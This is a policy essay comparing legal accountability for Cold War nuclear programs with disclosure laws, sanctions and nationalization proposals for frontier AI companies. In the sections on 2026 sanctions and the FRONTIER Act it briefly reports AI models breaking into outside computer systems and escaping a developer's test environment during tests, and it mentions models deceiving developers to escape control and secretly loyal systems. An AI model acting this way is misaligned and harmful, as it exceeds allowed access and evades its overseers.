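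In April 1947 two ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded at Texas City, Texas, killing more than 500 people. The government had ordered the fertilizer from former ammunition plants, to its own specifications, to help feed occupied Germany, Japan and Korea. The family of Henry Dalehite, who died in the explosion, brought a test case for about 300 claims totaling $200 million. The trial judge found that officials had been careless in planning the program, making the fertilizer and supervising the loading.

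In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government without deciding whether the trial judge was right about the facts. Officials had exercised judgment in planning the fertilizer program, so the Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for discretionary decisions covered them and the subordinates who carried out their plans. The court added that the Act did not make the government liable merely for owning something dangerous or doing something unusually hazardous. A private company can be liable for such activities even if it was careful, so this part of the ruling left people harmed by a state nuclear program worse off than people harmed by a private one.

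Three months earlier, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court had given the government another defense by allowing it to withhold evidence that would reveal military secrets. The widows of three civilian observers had sued after a military plane testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia in 1948. The Air Force refused to show its accident report to them or even to the trial judge, who then ruled in the widows' favor. After the Supreme Court's decision, the widows settled for $170,000.

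The Air Force declassified the report in 1996. It revealed little about the mission and showed that poor maintenance had caused the engine fire, according to ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the families went back to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Air Force's sworn statements had been false, but the court declined to reopen the case.

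### The sheep and the people downwind

In the spring of 1953 the AEC exploded eleven nuclear devices in Nevada. About 11,700 sheep were grazing in areas that received fallout from two of them, and 1,420 ewes and 2,970 new lambs died that spring and summer. The AEC investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation had not contributed to the deaths.

The sheep owners sued, and Judge A. Sherman Christensen found the AEC negligent because it had not warned the herders or tried to locate their flocks. The owners still lost in 1956 because they could not prove what had killed the animals. The government's experts testified that radiation could not have killed the sheep, and two of the three investigators who had thought otherwise had changed their minds.

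After congressional hearings in 1979, the owners asked Christensen to set aside his decision. He did so in *Bulloch v. United States* (D. Utah 1982), concluding that government representatives had deceived the court. He found that some AEC officials had continued their research partly to discourage or win lawsuits, because they thought the country needed the tests. Before the first trial, the owners had asked whether anyone involved in the investigation disagreed with its reports. The government replied that it knew of no one "who now disagrees," which left out anyone who had disagreed earlier.

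The federal appeals court for the region, the Tenth Circuit, reversed the trial judge in *Bulloch v. United States* (1985). The majority found that the sheep owners could have obtained the data, reports and witnesses before the first trial. It also noted that the Utah ewes lacked the thyroid damage found in sheep fed radioactive material in experiments at Hanford. It held that fraud on the court meant corrupting the court itself, so false testimony would not have been enough. Two of the seven judges dissented.

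The evidence leaves real doubt about what killed the sheep. But the AEC had set off the bombs, led the inquiry and chosen many of the experts, and it wanted the tests to continue. Ranchers who could read its data had no laboratories comparable to the AEC's.

People who lived downwind had more success in court at first. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs blamed fallout for about 500 deaths and injuries. A federal judge in Utah tried 24 of the claims as a sample. In 1984 he ruled against the government on nine and for it on 14, and left one open. He found that the AEC had not fully monitored the fallout or told residents enough about it. For example, officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern."

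In *Allen v. United States* (1987), the Tenth Circuit overturned all nine awards. The judges thought the government probably could have planned better, but held that negligence was irrelevant when officials were exercising discretion. The plaintiffs had not identified a specific AEC safety instruction that the test staff had broken.

This reasoning gives agencies an incentive to write vague rules. If an agency orders its staff to test the milk in every town, residents may be able to sue when the staff skip one, but they probably can't if the agency leaves the testing to the staff's judgment. Judge Monroe McKay agreed that precedent required the result, but complained that "the king can do no wrong" remained the rule in all but trivial cases.

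Uranium miners lost on the same ground when they sued over missing safety standards and warnings, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Begay v. United States* (1985). But the government's immunity had limits. Environmental Law Reporter's *McKay v. United States* (1983) describes a ruling that the government and two contractors could be liable under state law for contaminating land near Rocky Flats, the plutonium plant outside Denver. The Los Angeles Times' *$10 Million Paid for Contamination by Nuclear Plant* reported that five landowners later collected about $10 million, most of it from the federal government.

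### Indemnity for contractors

Residents could also sue the private company that ran a government plant, because contractors don't necessarily share the government's immunity. However, the government often pays the bill under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act as a bargain that limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and ensures that money up to the limit will be available to the public. In 2024 Congress extended the system for newly licensed power reactors to the end of 2065. Under a related part of the Act, the Department of Energy promises to pay the legal liabilities of its weapons-complex contractors after a nuclear accident.

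Since 1988 the Department of Energy has had to indemnify the contractor in every contract that involves a risk of a nuclear accident. By 2018 the limit on this indemnity had risen to about $13.7 billion per accident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) confirms that the indemnity applies even if the contractor caused the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct.

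Victims gain from this arrangement. They don't have to work out which of several companies can afford to pay, and the department can commit the money before Congress appropriates it. If the damage exceeds the limit, the president must send Congress a plan for full compensation, whereas a private company facing a very large claim might go bankrupt.

Indemnity gives the contractor less reason to prevent an accident. Congress tried to correct this in 1988 by letting the department fine indemnified contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules. But it exempted seven organizations, and when it ended the exemption in 2005, it capped a nonprofit's fines at the fees the nonprofit earned in a year. The department says the indemnity supports safety and that it could not carry out its work without one. That is plausible, since DuPont also wanted an indemnity before it built Hanford, but it better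 explains why contractors accept dangerous work than why they would do it carefully.

### The raid on Rocky Flats

The government tried to punish a contractor for breaking the law at Rocky Flats, a plant the government owned. In the late 1980s the plant agreed to pay $47,500 for toxic waste violations. The *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste" called the penalty the largest civil sanction yet against a federal facility.

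On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. In September its operator, Rockwell International, sued the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989) reported the company's complaint that its contract required it to break hazardous waste laws. Rockwell had an obvious reason to shift the blame, but Special Grand Jury 89-2 later blamed the government too. Its *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992) accused the Department of Energy, Rockwell and the next contractor, EG&G, of running "an on-going criminal enterprise."

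In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and agreed to pay $18.5 million, and in return prosecutors dropped the rest of their case. They charged neither the department nor any individual. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, the lead prosecutor in Denver had favored a fine of $20 million to $30 million and guilty pleas from some individuals. Justice Department lawyers in Washington had at first thought $1 million to $6 million might be enough.

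The fine was less than 0.2 percent of Rockwell's sales that year, which were about $11 billion. Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* recalled environmentalists' complaints that it was also smaller than the bonuses the company had earned for running the plant. The Los Angeles Times (1996) found that the case had done Rockwell little damage in the market. Four years after the plea, the company still got 28 percent of its revenue from the government.

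The neighbors waited much longer for a result. Thousands of homeowners sued Rockwell and Dow Chemical, the previous operator, in 1990. A jury found for them in 2006, and in 2008 a judge ordered the companies to pay $925 million. An appeals court threw out the award in 2010, saying the homeowners had not proved that plutonium had hurt their health or property. The homeowners settled for $375 million in 2016, according to the Associated Press (2016).

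Both companies expected the Department of Energy to repay them in full. The department accepted liability for some of the claims but could not immediately say how much. Kirkland & Ellis' *Big Suits* (2008) had reported that the indemnity agreements covered both contractors. If the department repaid everything, taxpayers paid about 20 times the amount of Rockwell's criminal fine.

### Compensation for radiation victims

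Congress created another route to compensation in 1990, three years after the downwind residents lost in court. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act pays people who became ill after exposure to nuclear tests or uranium work. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014) explains that applicants must show that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough and later developed a listed disease, but don't have to prove that radiation caused it. This avoids the question of causation, on which the sheep owners lost their case. Doctors usually can't tell whether fallout caused a particular person's cancer.

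The law lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and expanded it to people exposed to Manhattan Project waste and to downwind residents of New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded. Downwind residents now receive $100,000, twice the earlier amount. Applicants have until the end of 2027 to file, according to *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*.

The Justice Department's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026) lists 42,594 approved claims from before the expansion, worth $2.74 billion, and 14,479 denials. In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had awarded more than $1 billion under the new law and approved over 14,000 of the 67,000 claims it had received. Together the two programs have awarded at least $3.7 billion. But nearly 50,000 claims were pending in October, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending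 As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026).

People harmed by nuclear tests waited decades for payment. The government tested bombs in the air over Nevada from 1951 to 1962, so residents waited 28 to 39 years for the original law. New Mexico's downwind residents waited 80 years after the 1945 test. People in Guam are still waiting. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) describes a bill that the island's delegate introduced in August to expand the program again.

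The payments gave nobody at the AEC a reason to be careful, because the agency had been gone for 15 years when Congress passed the law and the money comes from taxpayers. Secrecy had also delayed many claims, as Colonel Haywood intended in 1947 when he listed lawsuits among his reasons for hiding human experiments. Still, the law's method could be useful for other hard-to-trace harms, including some that AI may cause.

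### Disclosure laws for AI companies

AI companies do not have sovereign immunity. Three recent laws also require their largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks.

| Law | Main disclosures | Protection for people who report problems | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Employees whose work concerns critical safety risks | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
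| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A safety framework, and safety incidents within 72 hours | The state's general labor law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Workers, under the EU's whistleblower directive | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, the power to fine in August 2026 |

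SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize the catastrophic risks from models they use internally and send the summaries to the state's emergency office. The summaries could cover dangers that system cards miss, but the public may see little of them.

California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in about $400 billion in 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

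SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A company is therefore safer in court if its promises are vague, as the AEC was with its plans for the Nevada tests. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without the safeguards its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It argued that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods.

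Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. The law has been in effect for less than a year, and the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers for only four months, so there is little record of enforcement in either place. The Commission can also demand documents and order a model off the market, which may worry a company more than a fine.

### Sanctions for the 2026 test intrusions

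As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 no regulator had fined a developer whose models broke into outside computer systems during tests. The main consequences were pauses and new rules that the companies imposed on themselves. The White House Accord that followed has no penalties.

The laws fit these cases poorly. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model could therefore break into a stranger's server without triggering the duty to report. The main federal hacking law generally covers only intentional access to a computer, and a company can say it never meant its model to leave the test.

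The owners of the systems could sue for negligence, but a company that suffered a brief intrusion may have little financial loss to claim. The same failure could do far more damage with a more capable model, so a penalty based only on actual losses would be too small to reflect the risk.

Light sanctions may have made companies more willing to disclose their failures. The companies published accounts within months, whereas Soviet officials hid the Kyshtym explosion for decades. Heavy fines for every reported intrusion might encourage developers to hide them. A law could avoid this by punishing concealment much more severely than the intrusion, but California's law caps penalties for hiding a reportable incident at $1 million, the same as for other violations.

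### Lawsuits and investors

Private lawsuits against AI companies have moved faster than the nuclear cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, less than two years after the boy's death, while the Rocky Flats homeowners waited 26 years for a settlement.

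A company can also face much larger costs than California's fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is more than half of what the government had awarded radiation victims under the original compensation law. The authors could match their books to a list of files, an advantage most fallout victims lacked.

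It would be much harder to sue over a biological attack or a major cyberattack. Investigators would need to show which model helped, and a developer would blame the criminal who used it. Even if the victims won, the damages might exceed everything the company owned. AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson fund, so the right to sue would help victims least after a catastrophe.

Investors have stronger protection in some respects. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a serious falsehood or omission, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Federal law gives established public companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but not in an initial public offering.

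The 1933 law caps damages at the price at which the company sold the shares. Anthropic raised about $117 billion, so it could in theory owe shareholders more than 100,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. An actual award would probably be far smaller, because it would depend on how much the share price fell because of the false statement.

The threat of such a suit can make a company disclose a danger, as Anthropic's November filing about faster AI research suggests. But the law protects people who paid too much for shares. A company meets its duty under this law if it honestly tells investors that it is taking a large risk with other people's lives, and the people at risk gain only the information.

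### Careers and criminal trials

Managers may fear losing their jobs more than a fine against their employer. The Soviet state imposed the harshest personal penalties in this comparison. In July 1987 a court sentenced Chernobyl's director, its chief engineer and his deputy to ten years in a labor camp. It did not try the designers who had known about the flaw in the control rods, although they could have prevented the accident years before.

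In the American cases, people sometimes suffered for raising an alarm. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the *Challenger* launch, told the Rogers Commission about the engineers' objections. The company then took away his responsibilities and restored them only after members of Congress protested. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, and lets those employees sue. It gives less protection to contractors and staff in unrelated jobs, who may also notice that something is wrong.

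Dismissal is a weak sanction if the people who impose it lose their own positions, as happened to most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

### Two studies of ownership

The cases show how state and private organizations can escape responsibility, but they can't show which does so more often. Researchers have compared larger numbers of public and private facilities in less dangerous fields.

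Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and about 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. They compared public and private facilities using statistical models that adjusted for other differences. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to violate the air rules, and 20 percent more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones. Among plants and hospitals that broke the air rules, public ones were 20 percent less likely to be fined.

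The researchers argue that public managers find it politically hard to raise prices or taxes to pay for compliance, and that these managers can ask elected officials to resist the regulator. Fines also have less force, because taxpayers or local customers pay them and a city can't easily close its water system.

This finding supports the suspicion that governments are lenient with themselves, as does the $47,500 penalty at Rocky Flats. It probably applies to enforcement under nationalization, especially if one department both owned the AI laboratory and policed it. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because most of the public facilities belonged to local governments rather than a secret federal program, and the researchers counted violations of established rules. A state AI laboratory might break more paperwork rules and still be more careful with its most dangerous model.

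Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied reactor safety after electric utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors in the United States, mostly around 2000. She compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at reactors that kept their owners. This method accounts for industry-wide trends and for lasting differences between plants. Her measures included fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures. The sold plants also generated more electricity.

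Most of the sellers were already private companies, so this is not a comparison between the state and private business. State commissions had set the sellers' prices and usually let them recover their costs. The buyers sold power in competitive markets, so they lost money whenever a reactor stopped. Hausman therefore tested whether a stronger profit motive made nuclear operators careless, and found no sign that it did.

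The Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups throughout and could shut down a reactor. The new owners also had a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults that threaten safety, because those faults also interrupt production. AI companies have weaker commercial reasons for caution when strangers would suffer the harm, and no American regulator has comparable powers over these companies.

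Hausman's measures could also miss a small risk of disaster, just as 32 weapons accidents without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If p is each reactor's annual risk of a meltdown, the chance that 50 reactors run for ten years without one is (1 − p)^500. This falls to 5 percent only when p is about 0.006. Ten years without a meltdown is therefore compatible with an annual risk of about 1 in 170 per reactor, or about one meltdown every three years among the 50.

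## What the comparison implies for nationalizing frontier AI

The reactors in Hausman's study changed owners but kept the same regulator. If the US government took over a frontier AI company, it would both own and regulate the company. The effects would depend on the proposal, because people use "nationalization" to mean anything from buying shares to seizing a company.

### What each proposal would transfer

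In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The same year, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that such a program would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI companies and cloud providers to join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought private investors might keep their shares, as they do in defense contractors such as Boeing, but officials would take command of the work.

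In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reprinted an October 30 column that called for the government to seize the AI companies, and added that their owners should get nothing. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the supply of essential materials and services. By reserving computing power for its own project, the government could in effect ban private training of frontier models without owning any company. Lawyers dispute whether the Act goes that far, and outright seizure would go further. The Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not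 seize steel mills on his own authority. Ackerman's plan would therefore probably need both an act of Congress and a great deal of money.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public stake in the largest AI companies in June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on them, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the stock, and a 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in America slightly more than $1,000. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares and try to block harmful decisions. Newsday reported that the tax would apply to any company with $200 million in annual AI sales. The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump has also proposed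 taking stakes in AI companies, but the White House had not said how large they would be or how it would use them.

With half the votes, the government could usually block a shareholder resolution, but shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive usually decides. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders had earlier promised the government equal representation on each company's board, which would bring it closer to release decisions.

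The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that the stake would change much. He expects the current owners to keep control while the government acquires "a conflict of interest when it comes time to regulate them" (Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) supported a full takeover if investors reject the companies, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Anthropic's share sale in November suggests that investors have not yet rejected Anthropic.

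### Soft nationalization as a forecast

Deric Cheng and colleagues argued in 2024 that the US government would probably gain control of AI companies step by step as its security concerns grew, and would nationalize them only as a last resort. They reasoned that a takeover would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and that officials could get most of the control they wanted without owning the companies. They listed thirteen kinds of policy tool, including oversight, restrictions on customers, limits on deployment and government shareholdings.

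By December 2026 officials had reviewed models before release, chosen OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 and discussed buying shares. Cheng and colleagues' forecast fits these events well, but it was broad enough to fit almost any new federal power. Its more testable claim is that the government would not take over a whole company. So far it hasn't, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. Cheng and colleagues were less accurate in expecting the government to avoid holding back American AI without an agreement that included China. The Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days without one.

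The Cairo Review expected the government to increase its control in stages, first requiring companies to report on their models, then attaching conditions to training and release, and finally building the models into military and intelligence work. Events have not followed that order. When officials restricted two companies' releases in June, federal reporting was still voluntary and the Pentagon was already using Claude. The Review names four developments that could lead the government to take more control: a model with a widely recognized dangerous ability, a major advance that regulators discover too late, military dependence on AI, or a breakthrough in China.

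### The case for state control

Aschenbrenner's case concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person. He argues that if it would be the world's most powerful weapon, a chief executive should no more command it than command nuclear missiles. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, but OpenAI's unusual board lost its first serious fight with its chief executive in 2023. The argument has some force even for weaker systems, because voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as they can a president.

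He also thinks that no private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal a model's weights. The government can investigate employees' backgrounds, watch them at work and put guards around a data center. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found it may be impossible to protect weights from a well-resourced state without government help.

A single project would also end the race between American companies. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks allow them to cite a rival as a reason to weaken their safeguards, but a merged project would have no domestic rival to cite. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a lead over China and use part of it for safety, such as by delaying a training run for three months if the tests look ambiguous. Competing companies would struggle to coordinate such a delay. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up when the facts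 change every week, though he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

### The case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, questions whether a merger would reduce the overall race. A larger lead lets a country slow down safely, but China might respond to an American project by creating its own. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, gains 6 months by pooling its computing power, and loses 8 because China does the same:

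12 + 6 − 8 = 10

The American project would then have less time to spare than the separate companies had. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Hadshar and Davidson add that bureaucracy could slow the American project, and that a government that had merged the companies to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that centralizing AI development would concentrate power. Rival companies employ people who can recognize misconduct in an AI project and who gain from exposing it. These companies also have to sell their best models to keep up with each other, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system for itself. A small group inside it could secretly train the system to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice. The project could adopt checks and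 balances or let companies sell its models, but its leaders might abandon those rules once they had enough power. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad," though they call this very uncertain.

Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and that the country does not restrain it by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons. But soldiers can refuse an illegal order. That restraint would be weaker if AI systems replaced many of the people whose cooperation a government needs, as he expects to happen inside the companies.

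Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, objects even to partial government ownership. He expects officials to favor some companies over others, slow innovation and push for models that give politically convenient answers. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. The AEC's treatment of nuclear power fits Kahn's description. Thierer's point about innovation is less persuasive to anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, since they might see a slower government project as an advantage.

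Thierer's best example is the Trump administration's recent use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The stake gave officials the power to keep the plant running, and they had a political reason to use it. Under the Sanders plan, a commission that halted a dangerous but profitable model might also cut every voter's annual payment.

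A state project might also lose the researchers it needs. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized laboratory in China could fall behind, despite privileged access to computing power, if its best researchers left. American researchers can change jobs even more easily, as OpenAI's staff showed when they threatened to move to Microsoft. Aschenbrenner expects the government to limit researchers' freedom to leave, which might keep some of them but would discourage others from joining.

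### The claimed gains and the Cold War record

State ownership would probably reduce commercial pressure on the people who decide how much risk to accept. It would not remove military urgency, which hurried the Manhattan Project even after Germany surrendered. It also might not end domestic competition. In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, although the government owned both.

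Congress could also limit the race between companies by applying the same safety rules to all of them, without nationalizing them. The case for nationalization is stronger if those rules would take too long to write or if companies would evade them.

The Commerce Department showed that the government can stop a model it doesn't own when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The department had no product to sell and no launch date to meet. If the government owned Anthropic, the same officials would be stopping their own project, and might also have to explain the delay to the Pentagon. The nuclear record suggests that they would be slower to act. The Air Force kept aging bombs on alert for years after Sandia's warning because it wanted them ready. A state program can restrain itself, as the naval reactor program did under Rickover, but state ownership alone would not reproduce his independence.

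Nationalization would probably make it harder for outsiders to see the work. A company can voluntarily publish almost anything it knows, while an employee of a classified project could go to prison for disclosing its work. Aschenbrenner notes that most of Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he wants the Senate to confirm the new project's key officials. Confirmation would let senators question the leaders at the start, but it would not give them access to the project's test results later. California also could not enforce its disclosure law directly against a federal laboratory.

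The protection against theft that would justify this secrecy is also uncertain. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce plutonium and test a copy. A thief with enough computing power could run a stolen model almost immediately, so security that would delay a rival's bomb may be inadequate for AI. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target. They note that the government could instead provide or require strong security at several private companies.

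People harmed by a nationalized model would have a weaker claim in court than people harmed by a company's model. Judges could treat a decision to release a model, or to skip a test, as an official judgment protected from lawsuits, as they did when the families in Utah sued. OODA Loop, a technology news site, describes a proposal to copy the AEC by having the government own the AI infrastructure and private firms operate it. Victims could then sue the operator, but the operator would probably demand an indemnity, as DuPont did. The government could also be lenient with its own laboratory, as the study of public utilities and hospitals suggests. Congress could avoid much of this by waiving immunity and setting up a compensation fund before the project began, but none of the main proposals for nationalization emphasizes either step.

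### Military or civilian control of the atom

Congress has already had to decide who should run a nationalized technology. In October 1945, President Truman asked it to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the Army had helped draft the bill. The bill would have created a powerful part-time commission and allowed serving officers to hold its top posts. According to Gosling, Leslie Groves and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy.

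Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's site history, they wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over. Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who helped them, objected that the bill would have the government judge how scientists could best do research. Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists considered nationalizing atomic research a fatal error and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation. Legislators listened because the scientists had technical knowledge that Congress lacked and public prestige from the bomb.

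Truman withdrew his support. On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put a commission of five full-time civilians in charge. Groves thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the armed forces to keep the bombs. He also argued that more eminent people would serve if commissioners worked part-time. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on June 1, 1946, after adding a military committee to advise the commission, and Truman signed it on August 1.

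Civilian control made a practical difference at first. The AEC kept custody of the nuclear weapons, and in 1948 Truman refused to transfer them to the armed services, although the military gradually took custody over the following decade. But the scientists' victory was narrower than it looked, because the final law preserved both secrecy and government ownership. Time's *All Over Again* observed that the senators already agreed on keeping the secret and were arguing only about who should guard it. The military also remained the AEC's main customer. In the spring of 1948 Louis Ridenour, a physicist who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, complained to the AEC's chairman in a letter quoted by Hewlett and Duncan that the agency was afraid to displease conservatives in Congress or the armed forces.

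### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, makes a similar argument for civilian control of AI oversight. She told Nolan that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus," where the June executive order had placed much of it. On July 23, 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, quotes cosponsor Erin Houchin, who pointed out that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending before a House committee in September.

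The companies would stay private under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A draft bill that Anthropic supports has the same thresholds, which Ackerman reads as permission for a model to kill up to 50 people. His reading is unfair, because the thresholds determine when a special power applies and don't legalize smaller harms, but he is right that the government could not use this power to prevent those harms.

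The bill sets out these steps for an emergency order:

- The secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem.
- The company can request a hearing, see the information behind the order and make the government show that the evidence is adequate.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew it.
- The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and notify Congress of every order within three days.
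- A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day.

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic almost none of these protections in June. Under the bill, the department would also have had to show that the Amazon jailbreak created a risk of catastrophe, which would have been difficult if weaker models could find the same software flaws. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners, might still be able to use other laws.

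Trahan's civilian agency would be the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, so its role would be a little like the AEC's. This civilian department also sent the secret letter to Anthropic. A new official would oversee AI security, but the secretary would appoint that official and could issue an order without the official's agreement. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put mandatory testing in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department has more experience with dangerous secrets, but it spent decades regulating its own weapons plants.

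The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire auditors licensed by the government. The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard with no numerical limit like Walske's one in a million. Companies would have to publish redacted audit reports, but the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get the full versions from the government. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill contains no whistleblower protections.

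Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government." If the government took over a frontier laboratory, the new rules might therefore not apply to its work. Congress left a similar gap for the weapons plants when it divided the AEC.

### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features, based partly on interviews with experts, that could make a centralized government AGI project safer. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development.

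| Feature | Cold War failure it would address | Failure it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and protected dissent | NASA's top launch officials never heard the *Challenger* engineers' objections | The general who received Sandia's 1974 warning had it in writing, but the old bombs stayed on alert |
| Pause rules | Engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | The shutdown button at Chernobyl made the reactor more dangerous |
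| A board with binding authority | The AEC could approve Fermi 1 despite its advisers' doubts | Presidents can choose compliant members |
| Auditors and a separate risk team | The bomb's designers judged its dangers themselves | A clean record can't confirm that a risk is tiny |
| A separate intelligence and planning office | Fear of a German bomb outlasted the German program | Intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet missiles |
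| Research on verifying treaties | Rivals could not confirm each other's restraint | A rival may refuse inspection |
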